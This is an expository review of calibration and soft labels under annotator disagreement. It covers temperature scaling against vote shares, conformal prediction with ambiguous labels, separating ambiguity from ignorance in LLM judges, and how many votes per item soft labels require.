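The table gives the sampled-label ECE, as a percentage, for two image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and two language models on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. Tao and colleagues fitted each correction on half the items and tested it on the other half.

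| Correction | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | RoBERTa-Large, ChaosNLI | DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature, voted labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Dirichlet, voted labels | 4.46 | 4.70 | 11.55 | 12.69 |
| Temperature, vote shares | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |
| Temperature, one random vote | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
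| Dirichlet-Soft, vote shares | 1.25 | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Temperature, smoothed voted labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |

The two Dirichlet rows use the same kind of correction with different targets. The correction does slightly worse than a single temperature when the targets are voted labels, but it cuts the error by about three quarters or more when they are vote shares. This is good evidence that the target matters more than the flexibility of the correction. On ResNet-50, the temperature rose from 2.03 with voted labels to 3.18 with vote shares.

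A low sampled-label ECE does not guarantee a better match on each item. Tao and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which replaces the model's top probability with the average vote share associated with it. On ResNet-50 it had the lowest ECE of any method, at 0.72%, but its Brier penalty against the votes was 0.115, worse than the 0.112 of ordinary temperature scaling. On both language models, it also had a far lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling but a worse Brier penalty.

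The method in the last row of the table needs no information about how annotators split. Tao and colleagues measure how far, on average, the model's probability for the voted label falls short of 1, and spread that amount evenly over all the labels. For example, if a model with ten classes gives the voted label 0.8 on average, the shortfall is 0.2, and every item gets a target of 0.82 for its voted label and 0.02 for each of the others. They then fit the temperature to these targets.

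This smoothing doesn't reflect which items divide people. A unanimous item and an evenly split one get the same target, apart from which label gets the highest probability. The amount of smoothing is based on the uncorrected model's confidence, which is what needs correcting. The method can do well only if the model's average uncertainty happens to be close to the annotators' average disagreement. The amount matters a great deal. In a separate comparison on ResNet-50, a fixed shortfall of 0.1 raised the error from 3.90% to 7.44%.

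Tao and colleagues also report results on two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST. They had no real votes for these, so they simulated annotators from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. Every image of a given condition had the same chance of each answer, so a textbook melanoma was as likely to cause disagreement as a borderline one. These experiments can therefore test whether a correction recovers the average confusion between conditions, but not whether it identifies the images on which doctors disagree. The paper's largest claimed improvements come from these simulated votes, where Dirichlet-Soft cut the error by up to 87%, compared with 71% to 84% on real votes. Smoothing cut it by 77% in one simulated setting but by only 9% in another, where it produced a temperature of 3.98 instead of the 2.68 that fit the vote shares.

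*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to hard and soft labels for nine combinations of model and dataset. In all nine, the temperature fitted to hard labels gave a worse Brier penalty against the vote shares. The gap ranged from 0.002 to 0.134, and averaged 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.079 on ChaosNLI. The smaller gap on CIFAR-10H makes sense, since people agree about most of its images.

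All nine gaps have the same sign, which is unsurprising because Dogah chose the soft-label temperature to minimise the Brier penalty on half of the test items and then measured the same penalty on the other half. Dogah chose the hard-label temperature to minimise the logarithmic penalty on a separate validation set. Part of the gap may therefore come from using different items or a different penalty. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures to the same items with the same penalty and still found a large gap, so the choice of items and penalty probably doesn't fully explain Dogah's result.

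Dogah also suggests that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. The gap grew slightly on CIFAR-10H and the SNLI pairs but shrank on the MNLI pairs. Dogah discounts the MNLI result because the models' accuracy of 50% to 53% was "near chance", although chance on three labels is about 33%. On the SNLI pairs, the largest model was also by far the least accurate, at 53% against 75% for the smallest, so the models differed in more than size. The largest language model had 340 million parameters, very small by current standards.

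### Prediction sets that leave out too much

Some systems express uncertainty by giving a set of labels instead of a probability. A skin-image classifier might return "eczema or psoriasis", with a promise that such sets contain the right label at least 95% of the time. Conformal prediction is a way to keep that promise without assuming that the model's probabilities are any good:

1. Collect items with known labels that the model did not see in training.
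2. Look up the probability that the model gave to the known label of each item.
3. Find the threshold that about 95% of these probabilities reach.
4. For a new item, return every label whose probability reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds on average over many items, as long as the new items are of the same kind as the old ones. It covers only the kind of label used in the first step. Stutz, Roy and colleagues point out in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) that if those labels were chosen by vote, the sets are only guaranteed to contain the winner of the vote.

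Suppose doctors split 70 to 30 between A and B on every item, while the model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With voted labels, every known label is A, so the threshold is 0.9 and the set for each new item contains only A. That set always contains the winner of the vote, but it contains a randomly chosen doctor's answer only 70% of the time. If the developer instead labels each item with one random doctor's answer, about 30% of the known labels are B, so the threshold drops to 0.1 and the set contains both A and B.

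Stutz and colleagues measured the effect using photographs of skin conditions. Several dermatologists ranked the plausible conditions for each photograph, and the researchers converted the rankings into shares, giving lower ranks less weight. Prediction sets calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage fell short of that target by 10% on average when tested against the shares, but calibrating on labels drawn from the shares closed the gap.

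One draw per item preserves the full guarantee, but the resulting sets vary with the random draw. Several draws per item make the results steadier. However, because draws for the same item are not independent evidence, the proof then guarantees only 90% coverage for a target of 95%. In the experiments, coverage stayed close to the target. Stutz and colleagues recover nearly the whole guarantee by setting aside some labelled items for a further correction, and *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers another approach.

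### Whether matching people means copying their mistakes

A system that matches people will also match their errors, such as the popular wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. In medicine, these errors could do serious harm. Suppose that 30% of dermatologists would call a certain kind of mole harmless, while biopsies show that only 5% of such moles are. A system that matched the dermatologists would give "harmless" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.05. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that vote shares approach the true probabilities only if the experts' answers follow those probabilities, and that finding out a patient's actual condition would often take invasive and expensive tests.

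This objection also applies to voted labels. When most annotators are wrong, the vote gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, while the soft label leaves some probability for the right one. The vote does better when the majority is right and the rest made careless mistakes. Which label is closer to the truth depends on why people disagreed, and we can't tell that from the shares alone. Baan and colleagues call separating real disagreement from noise an important challenge, and they rely on ChaosNLI's quality checks to limit the noise. Some probably remains, since even the trained annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study later withdrew some of their labels.

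Defenders of the view can also say that the figure describes people, not moles. "30% of dermatologists would call this harmless" is true even if those dermatologists are mistaken. But a reader may take 0.3 as the chance that the mole is harmless. Tao and colleagues open with such a reader, a radiologist who sees 90% confidence in a malignant lesion and may cut back on follow-up. They nevertheless propose matching the figure to annotators' votes, and they describe disagreement of this kind as irreducible, although a biopsy would often reduce it. In diagnosis, votes are a substitute for a missing test result, and the developer should use the test result where there is one. No such test exists for whether a remark is offensive, so the objection has much less force there, although the shares still depend on whom the developer asked. Baan and colleagues accept that shares from one population need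 not hold for another.

For some questions, people want to know the majority vote itself. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) collected judges' votes from the European Court of Human Rights, where panels of seven or seventeen judges decide many cases by majority. A lawyer who wants to know whether the court will find a violation needs a probability for the majority's decision, so ECE against the majority vote is the right test. The lawyer would need the vote shares to know how divided the judges will be.

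Xu and colleagues found that applying temperature scaling to a legal language model improved its ECE from 0.238 to 0.030 but worsened its mean DistCE from 0.262 to 0.366. On the few cases with split votes, DistCE improved from 0.410 to 0.283, but they attributed this to a temperature of 5.5 flattening all the predictions. Training the model on the judges' vote shares barely helped, with a mean DistCE of 0.258.

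Most of the rise in DistCE came from unanimous cases, which made up 93% of the test set. Part of the rise is due to how DistCE is calculated. A model that is right on three quarters of unanimous cases has a mean DistCE of 0.25 if it always reports 1, and 0.375 if it always reports 0.75, its actual accuracy. But there is also a real conflict between matching the judges' disagreement and expressing the model's own uncertainty. The judges agreed on these cases, and the model's lower confidence reflected its difficulty in predicting their decisions.

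## The view that ambiguity and ignorance need separate numbers

If a legal model gives a violation a probability of 0.75, a lawyer can't tell whether that reflects a predicted split among the judges or uncertainty about how a unanimous court will rule. With separate numbers for ambiguity and ignorance, the lawyer could tell which it is. Only ignorance shrinks as labels come in, so a team with both numbers can also ask for labels where they will help.

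### Two beliefs that both give 50%

A Dirichlet distribution can describe a belief about what share of an annotator pool would choose each label. With two labels, A and B, it has two parameters, which work like counts of labels already seen. Under Dirichlet(1,1), every share of A from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under Dirichlet(50,50), the share is very probably between 0.4 and 0.6. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, so a system that reports only one probability would report 50% for both.

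New evidence changes the two beliefs by different amounts. If the next annotator answers A, the parameter for A goes up by one. Dirichlet(1,1) becomes Dirichlet(2,1), and its average probability for A rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Dirichlet(50,50) becomes Dirichlet(51,50), and its average rises only to 0.505.

### Splitting a judge's uncertainty in two

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies this idea to AI judges. The judge predicts how the annotator pool would divide among the labels. A statistical model then works out how many real labels this prediction is worth, a number that Lail calls trust and measures in pseudo-labels. Finally, the model adds any votes that people have already cast:

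$$\alpha_x = \lambda_x\,\hat{q}_x + c_x$$

Here $\hat{q}_x$ is the judge's predicted distribution for item $x$, $\lambda_x$ is the trust, $c_x$ is the number of votes for each label, and $\alpha_x$ contains the parameters of the resulting Dirichlet distribution. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9, and ten annotators then split seven to three in favor of A. With a trust of 5, the parameters are 11.5 and 3.5, so the new estimate for A is 0.77. With a trust of 50, the parameters are 52 and 8, and the estimate is 0.87.

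Lail fits only the trust in the judge and leaves the judge's prediction unchanged. It uses a regression on features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction varies when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to items that people have already labelled. The regression picks the weights that make the collected votes most probable. Trust in the judge therefore rises for kinds of items on which votes are usually close to its prediction.

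The uncertainty about the next label then splits into two parts:

$$H(m_x) = A_x + I_x, \qquad A_x = \int H(p)\,\mathrm{Dir}(p;\,\alpha_x)\,dp$$

Here $H(m_x)$ is the entropy of the average prediction $m_x$, which is the total uncertainty. The first part, $A_x$, is the expected ambiguity: the entropy of each distribution $p$ that the pool might have, averaged over the belief. (It includes both differences between annotators and any one annotator's inconsistency.) The other part, $I_x$, measures ignorance, as the information that one more label would be expected to give about the pool. For the two example beliefs, the split is as follows:

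| Belief | Total entropy | Expected ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet(1,1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Dirichlet(50,50) | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

A team that ranks items by total entropy would give these two the same priority. But under Lail's formula for the value of a label, one more vote should reduce the squared error of the estimate over a thousand times as much for Dirichlet(1,1) as for the other.

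The ambiguity figure is only an estimate. Someone with the belief Dirichlet(1,1) knows nothing about the pool, which might be unanimous or evenly split, so the ambiguity figure of 0.500 is an average over all the possibilities. The figure can therefore rise as labels come in. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that as a learner sees more tosses of a fair coin, ignorance disappears and ambiguity rises to its maximum.

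### A test on dice with known biases

Lail tested the split on 500 simulated three-sided dice, where the probabilities of the three faces stood in for the shares of a pool. Each die came with either no description or a weak, directional or strong one. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, read any description and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Lail then revealed between zero and ten rolls of each die as labels. Because Lail knew each die's probabilities, the estimated ambiguity could be compared with the die's true entropy, and the estimated ignorance with the actual error.

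| Estimate | Rank correlation with true ambiguity | Rank correlation with actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Ignorance | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked its intended quantity and was nearly unrelated to the other quantity. With more rolls, the average ignorance estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the average ambiguity estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

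The result is encouraging but overstates how well the method would work on real items. The regression received each die's description level as a feature, which is close to a direct measure of how much information the judge had, and real items don't come with such a measure. Total entropy also had a correlation of 0.57 with the error, so separating out ignorance raised the correlation by only 0.09. When Lail used the dice to compare rules for choosing items to label, the differences were too noisy to show which rule was better.

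The judge also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each prediction. Error here is the Manhattan distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is twice DistCE and so ranges from 0 to 2.

| Description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

Lail gives two different error values for the directional level, 0.34 in the main text and 0.41 in an appendix. The judge was most confident when it had no information, and its confidence was only 14.8 when its predictions were almost perfect. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (rank correlation 0.22).

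Part of this pattern is reasonable. A die that comes without any description is normally fair, so a judge that doesn't know the dice are weighted can be confident in equal chances. A judge told only that a die is weighted has good reason to report almost no confidence. Neither point explains the 14.8, which suggests the opposite of Lail's claim that stated confidence was calibrated only near complete information. The judge may have understood the question differently, for example by reporting how sure it was of the next roll. Even so, a team that sent low-confidence predictions to experts would have sent many of the best ones.

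Stated confidence can still be a useful input to the regression. In a separate simulation, Lail gradually corrupted the stated confidence. When high confidence consistently went with poor predictions, the regression reversed the sign of the weight on confidence and performed as well as it did with uncorrupted confidence. The regression failed when confidence carried no information and the judge gave no other indication of how good its predictions were.

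### Choosing which items to send to experts

Lail's second experiment used the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI. The judge predicted how the hundred annotators had voted, and its average error was 0.458. For comparison, two halves of the votes on the same pair differ by 0.158 on average. The judge's stated confidence averaged 90.3 and had almost no relation to its error.

Lail used half of each item's votes to fit the model and supply labels, and kept the other half to measure error. Each item started with zero to ten labels. Lail then used a rule to choose 10% of the items (311) to receive more. The table shows the total error that the added labels removed across the chosen items.

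| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest expected gain in squared error | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. But counting labels, which requires no model or judge, worked almost as well as ranking by ignorance. The difference was 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1.

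The two rules performed alike because trust was nearly the same for every item, at about five pseudo-labels. When trust is constant, the items with the fewest labels usually have the most ignorance. The experiment therefore supports the advice to consider how much evidence an item already has, but it barely tests whether Lail's model can recognise the items that a judge understands poorly. Lail acknowledges this and says that no public dataset has enough votes per item, and enough variation in how well a judge understands the items, to test it.

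The comparison with entropy is also weaker than it looks. Before running the experiment, Lail planned to test the rule based on expected gain in squared error. Its advantage over entropy was 4.5, with an interval from −2.2 to 9.4, so the planned test was inconclusive. The ignorance ranking's advantage of 6.8 has an interval from 1.7 to 11.9, but it was one of several exploratory comparisons. These intervals account for the random choice of votes but not for how the results might change with other items. Both experiments used one judge model and one prompt design, and the votes in ChaosNLI came from screened crowd workers, not experts. Lail works at Composo AI, an AI evaluation company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

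Lail advises sending experts the items on which the judge is ignorant, not the ones on which people disagree. This makes sense if the aim of escalation is to estimate the soft label. But when users are evenly divided over whether a post is offensive, a content-moderation team may still want a person to make the decision and answer for it, even though another vote won't change the estimate much.

### Learning the difference from repeated labels

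*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same distinction through the data that a system learns from. It gives the example of a model that assigns many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be unclear, so that doctors would split evenly on each, or half the scans may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, but the model can't tell them apart.

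With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels say "cast" and half say "no cast", whether every scan is unclear or every scan is clear. A second independent opinion on each scan reveals the difference, because the two doctors disagree about half the time if the scans are unclear and always agree if they are clear. Without further assumptions, a researcher can't tell the two cases apart from single labels, however many there are.

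Lail's model has the same limitation. When an item has only one vote, the model's probability for that vote equals the judge's prediction at any level of trust, so the regression can learn about trust only from items with at least two votes.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same item, and let it see the first answer before it predicts the second. If the model already knows how the pool divides, the first answer shouldn't affect its prediction. If seeing the answer does help, the model was missing something. For a label A, the variance of the true share around the model's estimate is

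$$V(A) = p(A)\,\big[\,p(A \mid \text{first answer was A}) - p(A)\,\big]$$

Under the Dirichlet(1,1) belief, seeing an A raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.67, which gives a variance of 0.083. Under Dirichlet(50,50), the probability rises only to 0.505, and the variance is 0.0025. Johnson and colleagues prove that the formula is correct whenever the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. On CIFAR-10H, their method estimated ignorance better than several existing methods. Some of those, such as measuring disagreement among several trained models, can give very low estimates of ignorance when all the models give the same wrong answer.

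Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from two labels to any number. They guarantee that the estimated ambiguity matches the true ambiguity on average over all items that receive the same prediction, though it can be wrong for a single item. In their test on CIFAR-10H, the estimates improved as they used more labels per image, with a clear benefit beyond two. Images for which the model's uncertainty was mostly ignorance tended to be odd angles or close crops that people recognised easily, while those for which it was mostly ambiguity tended to be poor pictures that people disagreed about.

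The amount of labeled data that their correction needs grows with the number of possible labels raised to the power of the number of votes per item. With ten classes, going from two votes to three makes this factor ten times larger. Some outcomes also can't be repeated, such as the course of a patient's illness.

### Asking for a range

A Dirichlet distribution requires a definite belief about the shares. Even Dirichlet(1,1) assumes that every share is equally likely. The theory of imprecise probability avoids this by letting a person or system hold a set of probabilities without weighting them. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) traces this approach to work by Levi in 1980 and Walley in 1991. For the probability of A, someone might give a range of 0.48 to 0.52 if they know the pool is evenly split, and 0 to 1 if they know nothing about it.

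Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked language models for such ranges directly. For each possible answer, the model gives the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible one. Yang and colleagues then calculate a single score for the question by subtracting the sum of the lowest probabilities from 1. With two possible answers, the score is 0.04 if both lowest probabilities are 0.48, and 0.8 if both are 0.1.

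They tested this on word puzzles in which they could vary the two kinds of uncertainty separately. GPT-5-mini had to use examples to work out a rule for scrambling letters. They randomly put some letters of the answers in lower case, which added noise that no number of examples could remove. They varied the model's ignorance by changing the number of examples. With 80 examples, the model's ordinary stated uncertainty rose steadily with the noise, while the score from the ranges hardly changed. When they held the noise fixed and added examples, the score from the ranges fell along with the model's errors, but its ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high.

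The ordinary figure may have been less wrong than this suggests. The researchers ignored capitalization when they marked the answers, so the figure may have reflected justified uncertainty about capital letters, which didn't affect the marking. Random capitals are also very different from human disagreement.

On questions with one right answer, the benefit depended on the model. Yang and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Across three sets of 200 questions, ranges improved this figure by 0.04 to 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 did about as well with ordinary stated confidence as with ranges. The method still relies on a model's self-reports. If a judge can state 90.9 when it has no information, as in Lail's experiment, it could also state a narrow range.

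### Whether the two can be separated

The main objection to this view is that the distinction between ambiguity and ignorance depends on whose definitions are used. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that researchers' definitions contradict each other even in very simple cases. Suppose a judge knows that the pool is unanimous but doesn't know whether its answer is A or B. In the entropy split, the expected ambiguity is 0 and the ignorance is 0.693, the highest possible value for two labels. Other researchers measure ignorance by how many possibilities remain. By their definition, ignorance is close to its minimum here, because only two possibilities remain, and it is highest for Dirichlet(1,1).

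In this case, the entropy split gives the right answer about what to label, since a single vote would settle the matter. The conflict shows that "ignorance" needs a stated purpose, but it doesn't make the idea useless. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves accept that the distinction helps to choose which items to label.

They also argue that whether uncertainty can be reduced is partly a choice. A chatbot facing an unclear question can resolve seemingly irreducible uncertainty by asking the user what they meant. This is less of a problem for soft labels than for most applications. Once a developer has fixed the annotator pool and the instructions, the pool's split on an item is a fact that a large enough poll would reveal, and ignorance is uncertainty about that fact.

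Their empirical evidence is harder to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of ambiguity and ignorance had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. The ignorance estimates predicted disagreement among annotators about as well as the ambiguity estimates did. One reason is that a system that knows little about an item also can't know how ambiguous it is. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which ignorance affects estimates of how ambiguous a question is. Lail's dice show that ambiguity and ignorance can be separated when the judge's information varies independently of the true ambiguity and the regression knows how much information the judge had. They don't show that this happens with ordinary items.

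*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two words are too few for all the quantities that researchers want to measure. It also examines the information term that Lail uses for ignorance. This term only estimates how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, though it is often taken for the actual reduction. The estimate is often poor when data are scarce. Under Dirichlet(1,1), for example, the term is 0.193, but enough labels will reduce the total entropy by 0.693 if the pool turns out to be unanimous and not at all if it is evenly split.

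In the paper's experiments, however, choosing data by the information term led to better models than choosing by total entropy, even though the term was usually the worse estimate of the long-run fall. The paper suggests this is because the term tracks how much a model will learn from the next few labels, which is what matters when buying labels. This supports Lail's use of the term to rank items, but not treating its value as a measurement of a judge's ignorance.

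Neither number shows whether a belief is wrong. A judge with the belief Dirichlet(90,10) reports little ambiguity and almost no ignorance, even if the pool is evenly split. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore includes a separate term for bias, alongside terms for the spread of the model's beliefs and the remaining entropy. Estimating that bias requires comparing the model's beliefs with something outside the model, such as votes it has not seen.

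## How soft labels are built and how many judgements they need

How well a set of votes describes the annotator pool depends on how many people voted, who they were, and which answers they could choose. Developers also build soft labels in several ways, and the meaning of a value such as 0.7 depends on the method.

### Vote shares and their sampling error

The simplest soft label is the share of votes for each answer. When the pool's true share is $p$ and $n$ annotators answer independently, the standard error of the observed share is

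$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a true share of 0.7, this gives the figures below. With an even number of votes, a coin toss settles any tie.

| Votes | Standard error | Chance that the vote picks the minority label | Chance that all the votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 30% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 22% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 16% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 3% | 0.1% |
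| 100 | 0.05 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A developer needs about 80 votes on an item to estimate its vote share to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. Halving that error takes four times as many votes.

Small samples also make items look less contested than they are. When the annotator pool splits seven to three on an item, three annotators will all agree more than a third of the time. The entropy of their votes averages 0.40 nats, while the pool's entropy is 0.61 nats.

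With more than two labels, the errors on the separate shares can be added up. Li and colleagues use the expected squared error of $m$ independent votes, summed over the labels:

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(1-\sum_k h_k^2\Big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the share of the pool that chooses label $k$. For a pool split 70, 20 and 10 percent across three labels, the error is 0.092 with five votes and 0.0046 with a hundred.

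The size of the error also depends on what the share is meant to describe. Only the seven judges on a panel of the European Court of Human Rights vote on its case, so their split describes that decision exactly. It is only a rough estimate of how the court's other judges would have voted, because the sample is small and the judges have discussed the case with each other, so their votes aren't independent. In the votes that Xu and colleagues collected, about 60% of split decisions by seven-judge panels had a single dissenter. It is hard to tell from one such decision whether 5% or 30% of the court would have dissented.

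### Adding imaginary votes

Five votes for A and none for B give B a share of zero, although a pool split seven to three in favour of A would produce this result about one time in six. A model trained on that zero learns that nobody would choose B. Developers can avoid this by adding a small number of imaginary votes, $\alpha$, to the count $c_k$ for each of the $K$ labels:

$$\frac{c_k + \alpha}{n + K\alpha}$$

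Adding half an imaginary vote to each of two labels gives B a share of 0.08 when all five real votes are for A, and 0.005 when all hundred are. These values are means of a Dirichlet distribution over the possible shares, rather than observed shares. Each is a best guess at the pool's share by someone who started with a weak expectation that the labels were equally popular.

Another common formula, the softmax, looks similar but produces a different kind of number. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, applied it to hate-speech data with one to five votes per post. It gives label $k$ the probability

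$$\frac{e^{c_k}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}}$$

With two labels, the softmax depends only on how many votes separate them. Votes of two to one and three to two both give the leading label 0.73, four to one gives 0.95, and 70 to 30 gives practically 1. Dawid and Skene's model would assign the same probabilities to the leading label being the one true label if the labels were equally common and every annotator were right 73% of the time. The softmax therefore suits a question with a single correct answer. Khurana and colleagues wanted to capture disagreement, and the plain share or the share with imaginary votes is a better target for that.

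### Asking each annotator for probabilities

An annotator who is only 51% sure of A still votes A. If everyone in the pool feels the same way, the vote share is 1 and their doubt disappears. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tried to record this doubt. They showed 248 people 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, mostly ones that had divided the annotators of CIFAR-10H, and asked for three things:

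- the most probable class, with a probability from 0 to 100
- optionally, the second most probable class and its probability
- any classes that the image definitely did not show

The researchers spread any leftover probability evenly over the classes the person had not ruled out. If someone gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, and rules out five of the other eight classes, the remaining three get about 3% each. The researchers averaged about six such answers per image to make the CIFAR-10S dataset.

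A figure in this dataset is an average degree of belief. If everyone is 51% sure of A, the averaged label is 0.51, which describes how sure people are, and the vote share is 1, which describes what they would say. Collins and colleagues argue that vote shares can mislead because they omit individual doubt, but a developer who wants to predict votes needs the vote share. Their instructions mixed the two measures by also asking participants to consider how 100 crowd workers might respond. A participant who took this literally would have forecast the vote share instead of reporting a personal belief.

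Image classifiers trained on six elicited answers per image did about as well as those trained on about 51 votes per image. Their average logarithmic penalty against held-out CIFAR-10H labels was 1.37, compared with 1.33 for classifiers trained on the votes and 2.03 for those trained on hard labels.

Elicitation needs fewer annotators than voting but takes more time in total. Each elicited answer took a median of 32 seconds, while a CIFAR-10H vote took about 1.8. Six elicited answers therefore take 192 seconds per image, about twice the 92 seconds needed for 51 votes. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the method's advantage is unclear when annotation time is considered. It makes most sense where annotators are hard to find, as with medical specialists.

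It is also unclear how much the probabilities add. Collins and colleagues simulated a simpler form on which people only pick the two most likely classes, and each of the two gets half the probability. They estimate that this would take 77 seconds for six people. The penalty was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full method, each with a margin of error of 0.06. They conclude that the probabilities help, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

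### Weighted, simulated and constructed labels

Some developers give reliable annotators more weight. Suppose Ada's weight is 0.9, Ben's and Cleo's are 0.6, and only Ada says A. The weighted share for A is 0.9/2.1, or 0.43, which is the share of A answers in an imaginary pool where people like Ada are more common. Dawid and Skene's procedure gives 0.8 for the same three answers because it estimates something different, the probability that A is true. Both methods need enough answers from each annotator to estimate reliability.

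When there are no votes, a developer can simulate them from a confusion matrix, as Tao and colleagues did for skin images. Each image's soft label then depends on its known diagnosis. If doctors mistake 20% of melanomas for harmless moles, every melanoma image gets 0.2 for "mole". The 0.2 is the doctors' average error rate, not the chance that the lesion is a mole, which the developer already knows is zero. Some researchers instead generate the missing votes with a language model, but its answers may not vary the way people's do.

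Soft labels have no sampling error only when the researcher sets the chances, as in Lail's weighted dice or Tao and colleagues' artificial cluster with a 70 to 30 split. A label of 0.7 in such a task is exactly the chance of the outcome, so any gap between the prediction and the label is the model's error. These tasks are less realistic, though, because they leave out the disagreement that arises when people misread guidelines or hold different values.

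### Many votes on few items, or one vote on many

A developer with a fixed budget can collect more votes per item or label more items, and the better choice depends on what the votes are for.

Suppose the developer can afford $B$ votes, collects $m$ of them on each item, and wants an average over the whole dataset, such as how often people agree with a judge's verdict. The variance of that average is

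$$\frac{m\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true agreement rate between items, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of a single vote around its item's rate. Raising $m$ can only increase the total, so one vote per item is best. With 10,000 votes, and variances of 0.04 and 0.20, the standard errors are as follows:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
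|---|---|
| 1 vote on each of 10,000 items | 0.005 |
| 10 votes on each of 1,000 items | 0.008 |
| 100 votes on each of 100 items | 0.020 |

This assumes that a new item costs no more than another vote on an old one. Li and colleagues cite a related result by Dorner and Hardt (2026), who found that, under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling more items than on relabelling the same ones.

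The same averaging helps Tao and colleagues' temperature, which is fitted with one random vote per item. But a single vote on an item always gives a share of 0 or 1 and an entropy of zero, whether the pool is unanimous or evenly split. Separating ambiguity from ignorance takes at least two votes per item, and estimating one item's shares takes dozens. A team that needs both a calibrated judge and a way to check it on individual items could collect single votes on most of its data and a hundred votes on each of a few hundred items.

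### Where extra votes stop helping

A model trained on soft labels also learns from many items at once, so it may need fewer votes per item than a person studying a single item. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many votes per item such a model needs. Kohli trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, on 2,179 of the SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, with soft labels made from 3 to 100 randomly chosen votes per pair. The test set contained 467 other pairs, each with all 100 votes.

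Kohli used two main measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how far the model's predictions are from the vote shares. The entropy correlation shows whether the model is least certain about the pairs that divide people most. Using all hundred votes instead of the majority label improved the results, and the percentages in the table show how much of that improvement each number of votes achieved.

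| Training labels | Divergence (lower is better) | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0% | 0.48 | 0% |
| 3 votes | 0.154 | 81% | 0.57 | 51% |
| 5 votes | 0.149 | 85% | 0.59 | 62% |
| 10 votes | 0.144 | 91% | 0.61 | 74% |
| 20 votes | 0.140 | 94% | 0.63 | 89% |
| 50 votes | 0.137 | 98% | 0.65 | 98% |
| 100 votes | 0.135 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |

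Ten votes per pair were nearly enough to match the shares, but finding the contested pairs took 20 to 50. Kohli's explanation is that the divergence depends mostly on the majority's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, whereas entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Entropy computed from three votes per pair correlated at only 0.44 with entropy computed from all hundred, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20.

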